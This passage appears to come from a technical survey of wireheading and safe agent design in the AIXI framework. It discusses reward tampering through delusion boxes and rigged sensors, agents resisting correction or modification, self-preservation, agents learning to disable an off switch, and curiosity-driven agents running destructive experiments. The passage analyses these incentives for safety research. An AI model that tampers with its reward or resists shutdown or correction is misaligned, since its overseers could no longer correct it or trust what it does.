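Hibbard worked through two toy environments. In the simpler one, a hidden switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new position at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position. Its one sensor shows the switch, but the agent can overwrite the sensor with any value. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites the sensor, it loses track of the switch and its average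 falls to 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. If the designer had defined utility by the sensor reading, the agent could have overwritten the sensor with its prediction and scored 1 every time.

In the other example, the utility function depends on a variable that the agent never observes directly and must infer from two others. The agent again keeps its sensors accurate, because accurate readings improve its estimate. This motive depends on the environment being partly random. Hibbard points out that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment can predict everything without further observation, so it would have no reason to delude itself or to avoid doing so. He also says that he argues from examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents.

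The more serious objection is that a designer has to write the utility function before the agent has a model. Hibbard proposes writing specifications, such as a name, a physical description and some photographs, which the agent matches to structures in its model after a training period. A utility function might then be "1 when John Smith is healthy". He assumes suitable matching algorithms exist. If a specification matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching.

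In the toy examples, matching is trivial because exactly one variable fits the description. A learned model of the physical world may contain nothing that corresponds to John Smith, or several things that do. Photographs of John Smith match both the man and images of him on a camera feed, and an agent that attaches its utility to the images would again put pieces of paper in front of cameras. Matching is even harder in AIXI because its hypotheses only have to produce the right percepts, so two programs can produce identical percepts with completely different internal workings. Hibbard avoids that complication by using a single model in place of the mixture. Matching remains difficult with modern neural networks, since their internal states are also hard to interpret.

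### Reward as evidence about a utility function

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the convenience of reinforcement learning, in which a designer only has to give reward when satisfied. They imagine a principal, such as a chess referee, who has the true utility function $u^*$. The agent's action leads to a state $s$, the principal looks at it and issues an inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$. The agent never sees the inner reward. It sees the observed reward

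$$r = d_s(\check r)$$

where $d_s$ is the delusion function, which stands for whatever the agent has done to its sensors. With honest sensors, $r$ equals $\check r$. If the agent has rewired its sensor to report 1, $d_s$ returns 1 for every inner reward.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B(s \mid a)$ and $B(r \mid s)$ predict the state that an action will cause and the reward that will be observed there. $C(u)$ is a prior over utility functions. Together with a state, it implies how likely each reward would be if the signal were honest, written $C(r \mid s)$. The agent then values an action by the state it leads to, judged by the utility functions that the observed reward would support:

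$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\, C(u \mid s, r)$$

This does not prevent wireheading, because an agent that treats every reward as accurate evidence behaves exactly like one that maximizes reward. After observing $r$, the agent discards every utility function that does not assign exactly $r$ to the state $s$. The sum over $u$ therefore reduces to $r$, and $V(a)$ is just the expected reward.

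Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent's actions. An action is consistency-preserving if, in every state that the agent thinks might result, its two predictions agree for every possible reward:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

The agent may choose only among such actions, for which the reward it expects to see matches the reward implied by its beliefs about values. Under this condition, $B(r \mid s)$ cancels $C(r \mid s)$ in Bayes's rule, and the value reduces to $\sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$. The observed reward no longer appears in this expression, so the agent has no incentive to forge it.

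The condition is closely related to Armstrong's principle of conservation of expected ethics. The agent may learn from a reward once it arrives, but it may not base its choice of action on already knowing which way the reward will shift its beliefs. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge should not by itself make anyone more confident that there is milk inside, though seeing the milk should.

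Their numerical example is a chess program with two possible outcomes, a neutral position and a loss. The program is uncertain which of two utility functions is the true one. Both give the neutral position 0, but the true function, $u_1$, gives a loss −1, while $u_2$ gives it +1. The program assigns a prior probability of 2/3 to $u_1$ and 1/3 to $u_2$.

| Plan | Reward it predicts | Reward its beliefs about values imply | Does the rule allow it? | Value $V(a)$ |
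|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the position neutral, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1 (probability 2/3) or +1 (1/3) | The same | Yes | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at +1 | +1 for certain | −1 (2/3) or +1 (1/3) | No | 1 |

Without the rule, the program loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to give a reward of +1. It then takes that reward in a lost position as proof that $u_2$ is right and losing is good. The rule excludes this plan, so the program keeps the position neutral.

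In a slightly larger simulation, two agents chose among 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. The ordinary reinforcement learner always picked a state with its sensor stuck at the maximum reward. In most configurations of the simulation, the rule allowed the restricted agent to choose only states with accurate sensors.

The rule still allows some tampering. A sensor stuck at 0 passes in the neutral position, where the program predicts 0 anyway. Everitt and Hutter reply that self-delusion takes deliberate effort, so an agent with no incentive for it is unlikely to do it by accident. I accept this for rewiring a sensor, but I am less convinced when an agent can break its sensors by walking into a shower.

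The harder question is again where the utility functions come from. The prior $C$ has to agree with $B$ wherever the sensors are honest. One way to ensure this is to have the designer identify a few states where the sensors are known to be honest, then solve a set of linear equations for $C$. Two well-chosen states were enough in a simulation with ten candidate utility functions and seven possible rewards, but no such list of candidates exists for human values. A large pool may also contain a function that values the observed reward itself. No reward can be evidence against that function, because it fits forged and honest rewards equally well. Everitt and Hutter hope that such functions would start with too little weight to matter.

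Their proof also covers only one action and one reward, and they left the extension to a sequence of actions open. If a designer has the agent maximize utility by its current beliefs about values and update those beliefs after each reward, its utility function changes slightly at every step. The agent then has a reason at each step to stop its later self from learning.

### Would the agent keep its utility function?

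A repaired utility function is of little use if the agent replaces it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, let every action include a choice of the agent's next utility function. They then compared three ways of valuing an action. Write $u_k$ for the utility function that the agent holds at cycle $k$, and $h_k$ for the history up to that point. At cycle $t$, the values are:

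$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

The hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then, while the ignorant and realistic agents use their current one. The label "old" means the agent expects its current policy to keep choosing its actions, and "new" means it expects the modified policy to choose them.

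Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface through which a typed command can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that the program wins 60% of its games, that a win is worth 1, and that it would win only 5% if it stopped caring about its moves. Let each cycle be one game and $\gamma$ be 0.9. If the next game has weight 1, the weights of all games after the present one add up to 10.

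| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of typing the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 | Keeps its utility function |

The hedonistic agent looks forward to a future in which everything seems perfect. The ignorant agent cares about winning but doesn't see that typing the command would make it play worse, so it might type it by accident. Only the realistic agent cares about winning and foresees that it would play worse. Judging the future by the present utility function is therefore not enough to preserve that function.

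Everitt and colleagues proved that each pattern holds in general. Their proof for the realistic agent is by contradiction. If an optimal agent installed a successor that would respond badly to some percept, it could have done better by installing a copy of itself, so its choice was not optimal. Hibbard had already shown that an agent won't modify itself if it does so only when the change is a strict improvement. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. Both results assume that the agent knows what its modifications will do, which a real agent would have to learn.

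The theorem does not cover the percepts that feed into the utility function, so a realistic agent whose utility is its reward can still wirehead. A realistic agent will also defend a badly specified utility function against designers who want to correct it.

This makes value learning difficult, because an agent that judges the future by its present beliefs about values has a reason to stop learning, while one that judges by its future beliefs, as Dewey's does, has a reason to steer those beliefs. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post, argues that a conflict with one's future self can cause trouble even without self-modification. For example, a Go program that looks only a moderate number of moves ahead might limit its later options because it expects its future self to value moves in the "wrong" way. Everitt and Hutter's agent uses its future beliefs and relies on the consistency rule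 to keep it from steering them, which is a good solution if the rule still works when extended to many steps.

### What an agent can learn from a corrupt signal

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked the more basic question of whether any agent could find the true reward behind an unreliable signal. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. The model covers both deliberate wireheading and ordinary faults. In one of their examples, a house robot gets the maximum observed reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor.

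Their first result is that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which every true reward $x$ becomes $1 - x$ and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If its true reward averages 0.9 in one, it averages 0.1 in the other. The robot might suspect the shower's reward is false and bake cakes instead, but it cannot rule out that the reward for cakes is the false one.

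This is not very surprising, since a signal that might mean anything gives the agent no information. The next result is more damaging to the repairs in this section. Everitt and colleagues assumed that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful. They compared an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that uses observed reward only as evidence of the true reward. In the worst case, both lose almost as much as possible. If 100 states might be corrupt and only two are, the loss can reach 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

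Each state provides evidence only about its own reward, so nothing contradicts a corrupt state that shows a high reward. The evidence-based agent ends up preferring a particular value of the observed reward, and in some possible world a corrupt state shows exactly that value. These are worst cases in a specially constructed class of worlds, so they do not show that such an agent would usually fail, only that relying on evidence does not guarantee success.

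A designer who has no better data can build an agent that doesn't fully maximize observed reward. A quantilising agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, so it will probably miss a rare corrupt one. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, it loses at most about 0.06 per step under the same assumptions. The general version, for environments where an agent can't simply stay in a good state, needs far too much data and computation to be practical.

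Richer feedback helps more because it lets the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives corrupt feedback. If an ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the agent instead receives feedback about both states in each one, and the feedback is "0 and 1" both times, then those must be the true rewards, because otherwise both states would be corrupt.

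Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback and prove a general version. When at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. With three corrupt states, seven reports are enough, because at least four are correct and a majority vote gives the true reward. The agent's average loss then approaches zero over time.

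Careful human evaluations can meet the condition if they are given while the agent is back in the laboratory. Stories can also meet it, because they can describe any state from almost anywhere. Inferring values from a person's actions is less reliable, because those actions mostly concern the situation at hand. In one of their examples, an agent in a corrupt state keeps misreading the person's actions and concludes that the person wants to stay there. They note that this example had to be more elaborate than the one for ordinary reward, so agents that learn from actions may be less vulnerable than agents that learn from ordinary reward.

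The positive result assumes that the agent explores at random in a world with finitely many states and no traps. In AIXI's setting, an agent that explores at random may drive off the cliff. The majority vote also assumes that errors depend on where the agent is, not on which state it asks about. If people misjudge a state in the same way wherever the agent asks them, the reports will all agree on the wrong answer.

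## Agents that seek knowledge instead of reward

Each repair so far relied on the designer to provide either one utility function, as in Hibbard's proposal, or a pool of candidates, as in Dewey's. A knowledge-seeking agent needs neither, because its utility is the information it gains about its environment. It can calculate this from its own beliefs, without any external reward.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau proposed an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward. He did not consider AIXI fully autonomous, because it depends on a teacher to define its tasks by giving rewards. This concern had little to do with wireheading. He described his own agent as halfway between Solomonoff's theory of prediction and AIXI, because it acts, but only to explore its world as thoroughly as possible.

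### Utility from surprise

Orseau first assumed that the environment is deterministic, so that every hypothesis predicts exactly one percept at each step. The version that Ring and Orseau tested against the delusion box has the utility function

$$u(h) = -\rho(h)$$

where $\rho(h)$ is the total starting weight of all programs consistent with the history $h$. A low $\rho(h)$ means that the agent has ruled out a large share of its hypotheses. The agent counts only the utility at a single point, $m$ steps ahead, so it accepts slow progress at first if it will know more in the end.

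The earlier example with two buttons and three programs shows how a knowledge seeker differs from AIXI. Both agents press the left button first. If left gives a reward, only program A still fits the evidence. If it doesn't, B and C remain, and pressing either button in the second cycle will tell them apart. Starting with right could leave A and C, which make identical predictions for the second cycle, so the knowledge seeker might never find out which was true. But after left gives no reward, AIXI presses right because that will probably earn one, while the knowledge seeker is indifferent because it would learn the same thing from either button.

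Because $\rho(h)$ is also the probability that the agent assigned in advance to what it saw, the agent in effect seeks surprises. A close variant uses $-\log \rho(h)$, which values very improbable percepts even more. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, treat both variants as reliable knowledge seekers only in deterministic environments, where a surprise always rules out some hypothesis. When chance is involved, a surprise may not rule out any.

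### A coin that stays surprising

Suppose an agent can flip a coin that it believes has a 50% chance of being fair and a 50% chance of having heads on both sides. The agent can also open a door, and it believes there is a 90% chance of finding an empty room behind it and a 10% chance of finding a staircase.

Entropy measures the agent's uncertainty in bits. For possibilities with probabilities $p_i$, it is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which gives 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities and 0 for certainty. With the logarithmic utility, the agent's expected gain from each action equals the entropy of its prediction, so researchers call the agent entropy-seeking.

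Before the first flip, the agent gives heads a probability of 3/4, a prediction with an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the coin lands tails, the agent learns that it is fair and therefore maximally unpredictable, so every later flip is worth a full bit. Opening the door would yield only 0.47 bits, once, so the agent keeps flipping the coin forever and never opens the door.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, removed this flaw by measuring the change in the agent's beliefs instead of its surprise. If $w$ stands for the agent's weights on its hypotheses, the utility of the percept at step $t$ is the drop in their entropy:

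$$u_t = \mathrm{Ent}\big(w(\cdot \mid h_{<t})\big) - \mathrm{Ent}\big(w(\cdot \mid h_{1:t})\big)$$

The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin. Tails would reduce this to 0. Heads would lower the probability that the coin is fair to 1/3, which leaves 0.92 bits. Since heads has a probability of 3/4, the agent expects to have 0.69 bits left after the flip, an expected information gain of 0.31 bits.

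| Action | Expected utility if the agent seeks entropy | Expected utility if it seeks information |
|---|---|---|
| First flip of the coin | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Each flip after a tail | 1 | 0 |
| Opening the door for the first time | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Opening it again | 0 | 0 |

The information-seeking agent opens the door, and flips the coin only until it has seen a tail or is nearly sure that the coin has no tails side. For the first flip, the two columns differ by 0.5 bits. This difference is pure noise, because the coin has a 1/2 chance of being fair and a fair flip carries 1 bit of randomness. The two agents agree about the door because what is behind it does not depend on chance. Leike notes that the two definitions coincide whenever all the hypotheses are deterministic.

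The expected gain can also be written as

$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the prediction of the hypothesis $\nu$ differs from that of the mixture ξ. The agent has the name KL-KSA for this reason. If all the remaining hypotheses make the same prediction, the mixture makes it too, and every divergence is zero. A percept has value only if the hypotheses disagree about it, however random it may be.

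Semimeasures, whose probabilities can sum to less than 1, cause a smaller problem. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives an example with two environments that an agent can tell apart only by taking one particular action. An agent that has not rescaled its probabilities to sum to 1 may fail to seek knowledge there, even though both environments are deterministic.

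### What the agent learns in the end

Orseau proved that his first agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments, for a certain class of horizon functions (the rules that set how much each future step counts). Measured by the agent's own utility, the difference in value between its policy and the best possible policy shrinks to zero over time, so it eventually explores as well as any agent could. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it has to weigh exploration against reward. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said that for the knowledge seeker "exploration is exploitation", so it never has to choose between them.

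A simple argument suggests that the information-seeking version should succeed at learning. The gains add up to the agent's starting entropy minus its current entropy, so it cannot expect to gain more in total than its starting entropy, which in the example is 1 bit for the coin and 0.47 bits for the door. If the starting entropy is finite, the expected gains must eventually become small. The agent always follows the most informative plan within its horizon, so when that plan's expected gain is small, every other plan within that horizon also has a small expected gain.

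Orseau and colleagues show that a knowledge-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. AIXI may learn only the consequences of the actions it takes, and so may stay wrong forever about the others. But even a knowledge-seeking agent can't rule out every false hypothesis. For example, no experiment today can distinguish the hypothesis that a coin will always be fair from the hypothesis that it will be fair until next century and then land only on heads.

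The result also requires realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. This matters because entropy measures how confident the agent is, not whether it is right. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time, but the agent considers only a fair coin and a two-headed one. The first tail convinces it that the coin is fair. Its entropy falls to zero, it collects its full utility, and it has no reason to keep studying the coin, even though its belief is false. The theorem covers AIXI's enormous class of hypotheses, but a practical agent with a smaller class could easily become certain of something false.

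### The delusion box again

Orseau explained to Muehlhauser that an agent cannot fake knowledge by writing to its own inputs, because it already knows what it would write. If it writes a 1, it learns nothing from reading the 1 back.

Ring and Orseau compare how much weight remains after the agent uses a delusion box and after it studies the inner environment. Suppose all environments with a delusion box have a combined starting weight of $2^{-10}$, and the true environment has a weight of $2^{-100}$. If the agent feeds itself invented observations, it can at best confirm that it lives in some world with a box, which leaves a weight of $2^{-10}$ and gains it at most 10 bits of information. If it studies the inner environment, it can reduce the remaining weight towards $2^{-100}$ and gain up to 100 bits.

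They claim only that the agent will not use the box *consistently*. It may well try the box to learn how it works. Their argument is about an agent that already knows the true environment when it plans, and they merely expect the learning agent to behave similarly. Hibbard's remark that their arguments are not complete proofs therefore applies to this argument as much as to the one about the reward maximizer.

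The claim is also weaker for the first agent than for the second. Ring and Orseau's box runs a program the agent wrote, so the agent can predict the program's output for a known input. If the box also contained a source of true randomness, the entropy-seeking agent could fill its inputs with noise and ignore the world from then on. Orseau conceded that his 2011 agent might watch television static forever, and that one could fairly call this self-delusion.

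KL-KSA has a better defence against the delusion box. The box's output can contain no more information about the world than the observation it is computed from, and added noise contributes none. An unaltered sensor is therefore always at least as good as an altered one, but a knowledge seeker with nothing left to learn has no reason to prefer it. The same is true of Hibbard's agent once it can predict everything.

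A knowledge-seeking agent that could wipe its memory might do so in order to learn everything again. An agent that counts only the gains from learning could repeat this forever, but one that also counts forgetting as a loss would gain nothing, because the entropy it regains by forgetting cancels the entropy it later removes by relearning. AIXI's framework rules out such tampering by placing the agent's memory outside the environment. Orseau told Muehlhauser that a real agent could not rely on that and would find changes to its memory hard to detect.

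He also suggested, though he wasn't completely sure, that knowledge might be the only non-trivial utility an agent cannot fake. This is probably too strong, since Hibbard's agent with the hidden switch also left its sensor alone. But Hibbard had to specify which part of the model that agent should care about. Information gain doesn't require this, which may be its most useful property.

### Knowledge seekers and AIXI in a maze

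In AIXIjs, the program that runs small versions of AIXI in a maze, a knowledge seeker and AIXI differ only in their utility functions. Aslanides and colleagues describe a grid in which the agent can sense only whether each of the four neighbouring tiles is a wall. It loses 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. A dispenser tile gives 100 points with a fixed probability, and looks like an empty tile until it does.

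In the simpler of the two models, the agent knows everything about the grid except where the dispenser is. On a ten-by-ten grid this gives 100 hypotheses, or about 6.6 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely. Both AIXI and the knowledge seeker have a reason to search, and both learn where the dispenser is from the first reward. AIXI then stays there to collect more. The knowledge seeker has no uncertainty left, so it values all actions equally from then on. In the other model, the agent must also learn where the walls are, how many dispensers there are, and how often they give reward, so a knowledge seeker has a reason to keep exploring after AIXI has stopped.

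Aslanides scored AIXI by its average reward and the knowledge seekers by the share of reachable tiles they visited. Neither score shows which agent is better overall, since an agent that stays on a dispenser will explore little and an agent that explores the maze will miss reward.

He also tested the noise problem by putting a tile that produces random percepts next to the starting position. Over 50 runs, both entropy-seeking variants stopped exploring and watched the tile, while KL-KSA ignored it and explored the maze. The tile had so many possible percepts that each was less probable than anything the agents expected to see elsewhere. The experiment confirms that the flaw exists, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary noise would trap an agent.

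### Is curiosity safe?

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge seeker "may be best suited" to implement artificial general intelligence. It was the only one of their four learning agents that behaved as its designers intended. It has no reward channel to corrupt, and it has a lasting reason to keep its sensors accurate. An overseer could expect it to study the real world, whereas a reward maximizer might study only the device that delivers its reward.

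A knowledge-seeking agent that behaves as intended could still harm people, because it was intended only to learn and nothing in its utility function protects them. People matter to it only until it can fully predict them. It would also value learning how a city copes without electricity as much as learning anything else that provides the same number of bits of information, and cutting the power would be the quickest way to find out.

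A knowledge-seeking agent would preserve whatever it still wants to study, but only for a time. Suppose it can learn 1 bit a day by watching a lake, or 50 bits in one day by poisoning the lake, after which there is nothing more to learn there. An agent that looks one day ahead poisons the lake at once. An agent with exactly a year learns most by watching for 364 days and poisoning the lake on the last, for a total of 414 bits. A longer horizon delays the destructive experiment, but the agent still learns more by eventually running it.

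Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It avoids them because a trap would end its learning, but a disaster for everyone else may leave it with plenty to learn and might even be unusually informative. The agent also can't avoid a trap it doesn't know about, and exploration is how agents run into those. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post about the dangers of exploration, recommends leaving exploration to a person or some other trusted entity, which a knowledge seeker cannot do because exploring is all it does.

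A knowledge-seeking agent is also hard to direct. Without rewards, a designer has no obvious way to make it study cancer instead of the arrangement of sand on a beach. The definition works for any countable class of hypotheses, so the designer could restrict the class to hypotheses about cancer. The agent would then ignore the sand, but it would have a strong reason to experiment on patients, and the restricted class might well exclude the true hypothesis. Ring and Orseau add that a knowledge-seeking agent would try to stop others from modifying it, since a modified agent might no longer choose its actions intelligently.

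The case for the knowledge seeker as a safe agent is weak. Replacing reward with knowledge solves the problem of forged rewards, but it also removes any specification of what people want, which was the purpose of the rewards.

### Curiosity as a component

A few researchers have kept knowledge as the agent's only goal. *QKSA* (2023), short for "Quantum Knowledge Seeking Agent", treats modelling an unknown environment as the general task of an agent in the AIXI tradition. Other researchers have used information gain as one part of a reward-seeking agent.

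BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, normally acts as AIXI does, but it also calculates how much information it could expect to gain by following a knowledge-seeking policy. If the amount exceeds a threshold, BayesExp follows that policy for one "effective horizon", the number of steps that carry nearly all of the weight it gives to future reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the next 459 steps carry 99% of the weight, so a burst of exploration would last 459 steps. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent keeps exploring for smaller and smaller gains.

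These bursts guarantee that, averaged over time, the difference between BayesExp's expected reward and the best achievable goes to zero in every environment of its class. AIXI has no such guarantee. But BayesExp still maximizes reward between bursts, so it has AIXI's incentive to take over its reward signal, and its extra exploration makes it more likely to find out how. Some later, more cautious designs also use expected information gain to decide when to explore, but have a human mentor do the exploring.

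## Death, self-preservation and shutdown

In the delusion-box argument, the agents cannot die, so they risk nothing by tampering with their inputs. In the second half of the same paper, Ring and Orseau moved the agent's code into the environment, which can read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs this code or whatever replaces it, so an agent in effect dies when other code replaces its own.

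"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" compares the reward maximizer with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step if its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. In the paper's simplest case, the only program that can replace the agent is a "simpleton" that repeats the same action forever and sets the delusion box so that it always shows a reward of 0. While the reward maximizer's code is intact, it can set the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the two agents maximize the same number and behave identically. A floor-cleaning agent of this kind would clean only if that helped to keep its code intact, for example because its owner would otherwise replace it.

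The argument covers only an agent that already knows its environment, though Ring and Orseau think it is reasonable to expect a learning agent to behave the same way in the long run. The argument also depends on a delusion box that works perfectly. If the agent could get reward only by doing its intended task, it would still protect its code, but it would also have to do the task.

A survival agent may also stop exploring. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it never takes that action again, even if the action later becomes harmless.

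### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found a form of death that was already present in AIXI's definition. AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure, and they read the probability missing from it as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. For a history $h$, an action $a$ and an environment $\nu$, this chance is

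$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

If the agent gives one percept a probability of 0.7, another 0.2 and all others 0, the remaining 0.1 is its chance of dying. The word "death" fits because the agent chooses each action in response to the latest percept, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again.

One could instead represent death as a state that the agent can never leave, in which it receives the same percept forever. Martin and colleagues proved that the two definitions are equivalent for an agent that maximizes expected reward, provided that the death state has a reward of 0. Moving all the missing probability to a special death percept leaves the probability and reward of every ordinary percept unchanged. Each new term in the sum is multiplied by a reward of 0, so the value of every policy stays the same. AIXI therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, although its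 formula has no term for death.

### Subtracting 1 from every reward

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that an agent can either live forever with a reward of 0.2 per step or jump off a cliff. If we measure value as a discounted average per step, living is worth 0.2 and jumping is worth 0, so the agent lives. If we then subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −0.8 but jumping is still worth 0, so the agent jumps.

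Martin and colleagues proved that if no reward is negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, as long as some other action has a positive value. They also proved that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such a lethal action whenever one is available.

This is surprising because ordinary reinforcement learning theory says that adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. When the probabilities always sum to 1, the agent receives a reward at every step whatever it does, so adding $c$ to every reward raises the average of every policy by exactly $c$ and the best policy remains the best. With a semimeasure, the constant stops arriving when the agent dies. If $D(\pi)$ is the discounted share of the future in which the agent expects to be alive under the policy $\pi$, then

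$$V_{\text{new}}(\pi) = V_{\text{old}}(\pi) + c\,D(\pi)$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward rewards the agent for staying alive, or penalizes it if $c$ is negative. This can change the agent's choice even when neither option is immediate death. Suppose a safe job gives a reward of 0.2 per step and a dangerous job gives 0.5, but the agent expects to live for only half of its discounted future in the dangerous job. The dangerous job is then worth 0.25, so the agent prefers it. If we add 1 to every reward, the dangerous job is worth 0.75 and the safe one 1.2, so the agent chooses the safe job instead. Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of rewards determines how strongly the agent tries to preserve itself.

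The same effect occurs in practical reinforcement learning, which usually divides experience into episodes and counts no reward after an episode ends. A designer might give a maze robot a reward of −0.1 per step to make it hurry, and 1 for reaching an exit 40 steps away. Leaving by the exit then totals −3, while ending the episode by falling into a pit on the first step totals −0.1. If the reward per step is +0.1 instead, the robot gets 5 by leaving and 100 by wandering until a limit of 1,000 steps. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) makes the same point about an off switch. If shutdown gives a return of 0, an agent gains by either avoiding or seeking it, unless the reward it expects from carrying on is exactly zero.

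A maze designer can solve this by attaching a large penalty to the pit, because they know which events end the episode. AIXI's designer could also add an explicit death percept with its own reward, but programs that stop printing would still count as 0.

### What AIXI learns from staying alive

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate the danger, and its estimate becomes too optimistic. Suppose every step carries a 10% chance of death, and AIXI considers both the true hypothesis and a safe one that predicts the same percepts in the same proportions but no deaths. The safe hypothesis assigns a probability of 1 to surviving each step, while the true one assigns 0.9. Each step AIXI survives therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the true hypothesis by 0.9. Fewer than one agent in a thousand would survive 66 steps, but any that did would consider the safe hypothesis more probable,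 even if it had started out a thousand times less likely than the true one.

Only the agent's own death could be evidence for the true hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from that. Seeing other robots destroyed wouldn't help it choose between the two hypotheses, since both predict what happens to other robots equally well. AIXI expects less danger as it survives more of it, and Martin and colleagues proved that its estimate of its chance of death eventually falls to zero along the path it actually takes, whatever the true risk.

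AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. If it has always stayed away from a cliff, the hypotheses that jumping is fatal and that jumping is harmless have predicted everything equally well, so their relative odds haven't changed since the start. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns it will live forever, but doesn't necessarily learn that no action could kill it.

### Is the missing probability really a chance of death?

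A program that stops printing might describe a world in which the agent dies, but it might also be a poor predictor stuck in a loop. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance. The agent then considers every way of distributing it over possible futures and values a policy by the worst of them.

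When the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future gives a reward of 0 forever, so this rule gives the same values as the death reading. Subtracting 1 from every reward also lowers the worst future's reward to −1 forever. Jumping off the cliff is then worth −1 and living is worth −0.8, so the suicidal behaviour disappears.

The two readings can also differ when every reward is positive. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, the percepts stop with probability 1/2. Each step into the future halves a reward's weight. If the missing probability means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3, compared with 1 for the safe action. If it means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 forever, because the environment has no lower reward. The risky action is then worth 4/3, so the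 agent chooses it.

Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, but their alternative weakens the claim that AIXI's mathematics contains a natural theory of death. The results on negative rewards still hold for any agent whose rewards actually stop at death, including the maze robot.

### Interruptions that don't change what the agent learns

An operator may want to stop an agent only for a while. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, gives the example of a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. Because the robot gets no reward for those interrupted trips, its reward for going outside averages 0.5, ignoring walking time, so it learns to stay inside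 and sort. A more capable robot might learn to disable its off switch.

Armstrong had earlier suggested paying the agent compensation for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, proposed instead that an interruption should temporarily replace the agent's policy. From the agent's point of view, it looks as if it chose the forced actions itself. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the one that the operator imposes, such as standing still, the agent acts according to

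$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

Here $I(h)$ is the probability that the agent should be interrupted after history $h$, for instance because someone has pressed the button, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent then obeys. $\theta_t$ must start below 1, because constant interruptions could prevent the agent from exploring, but approach 1 over time.

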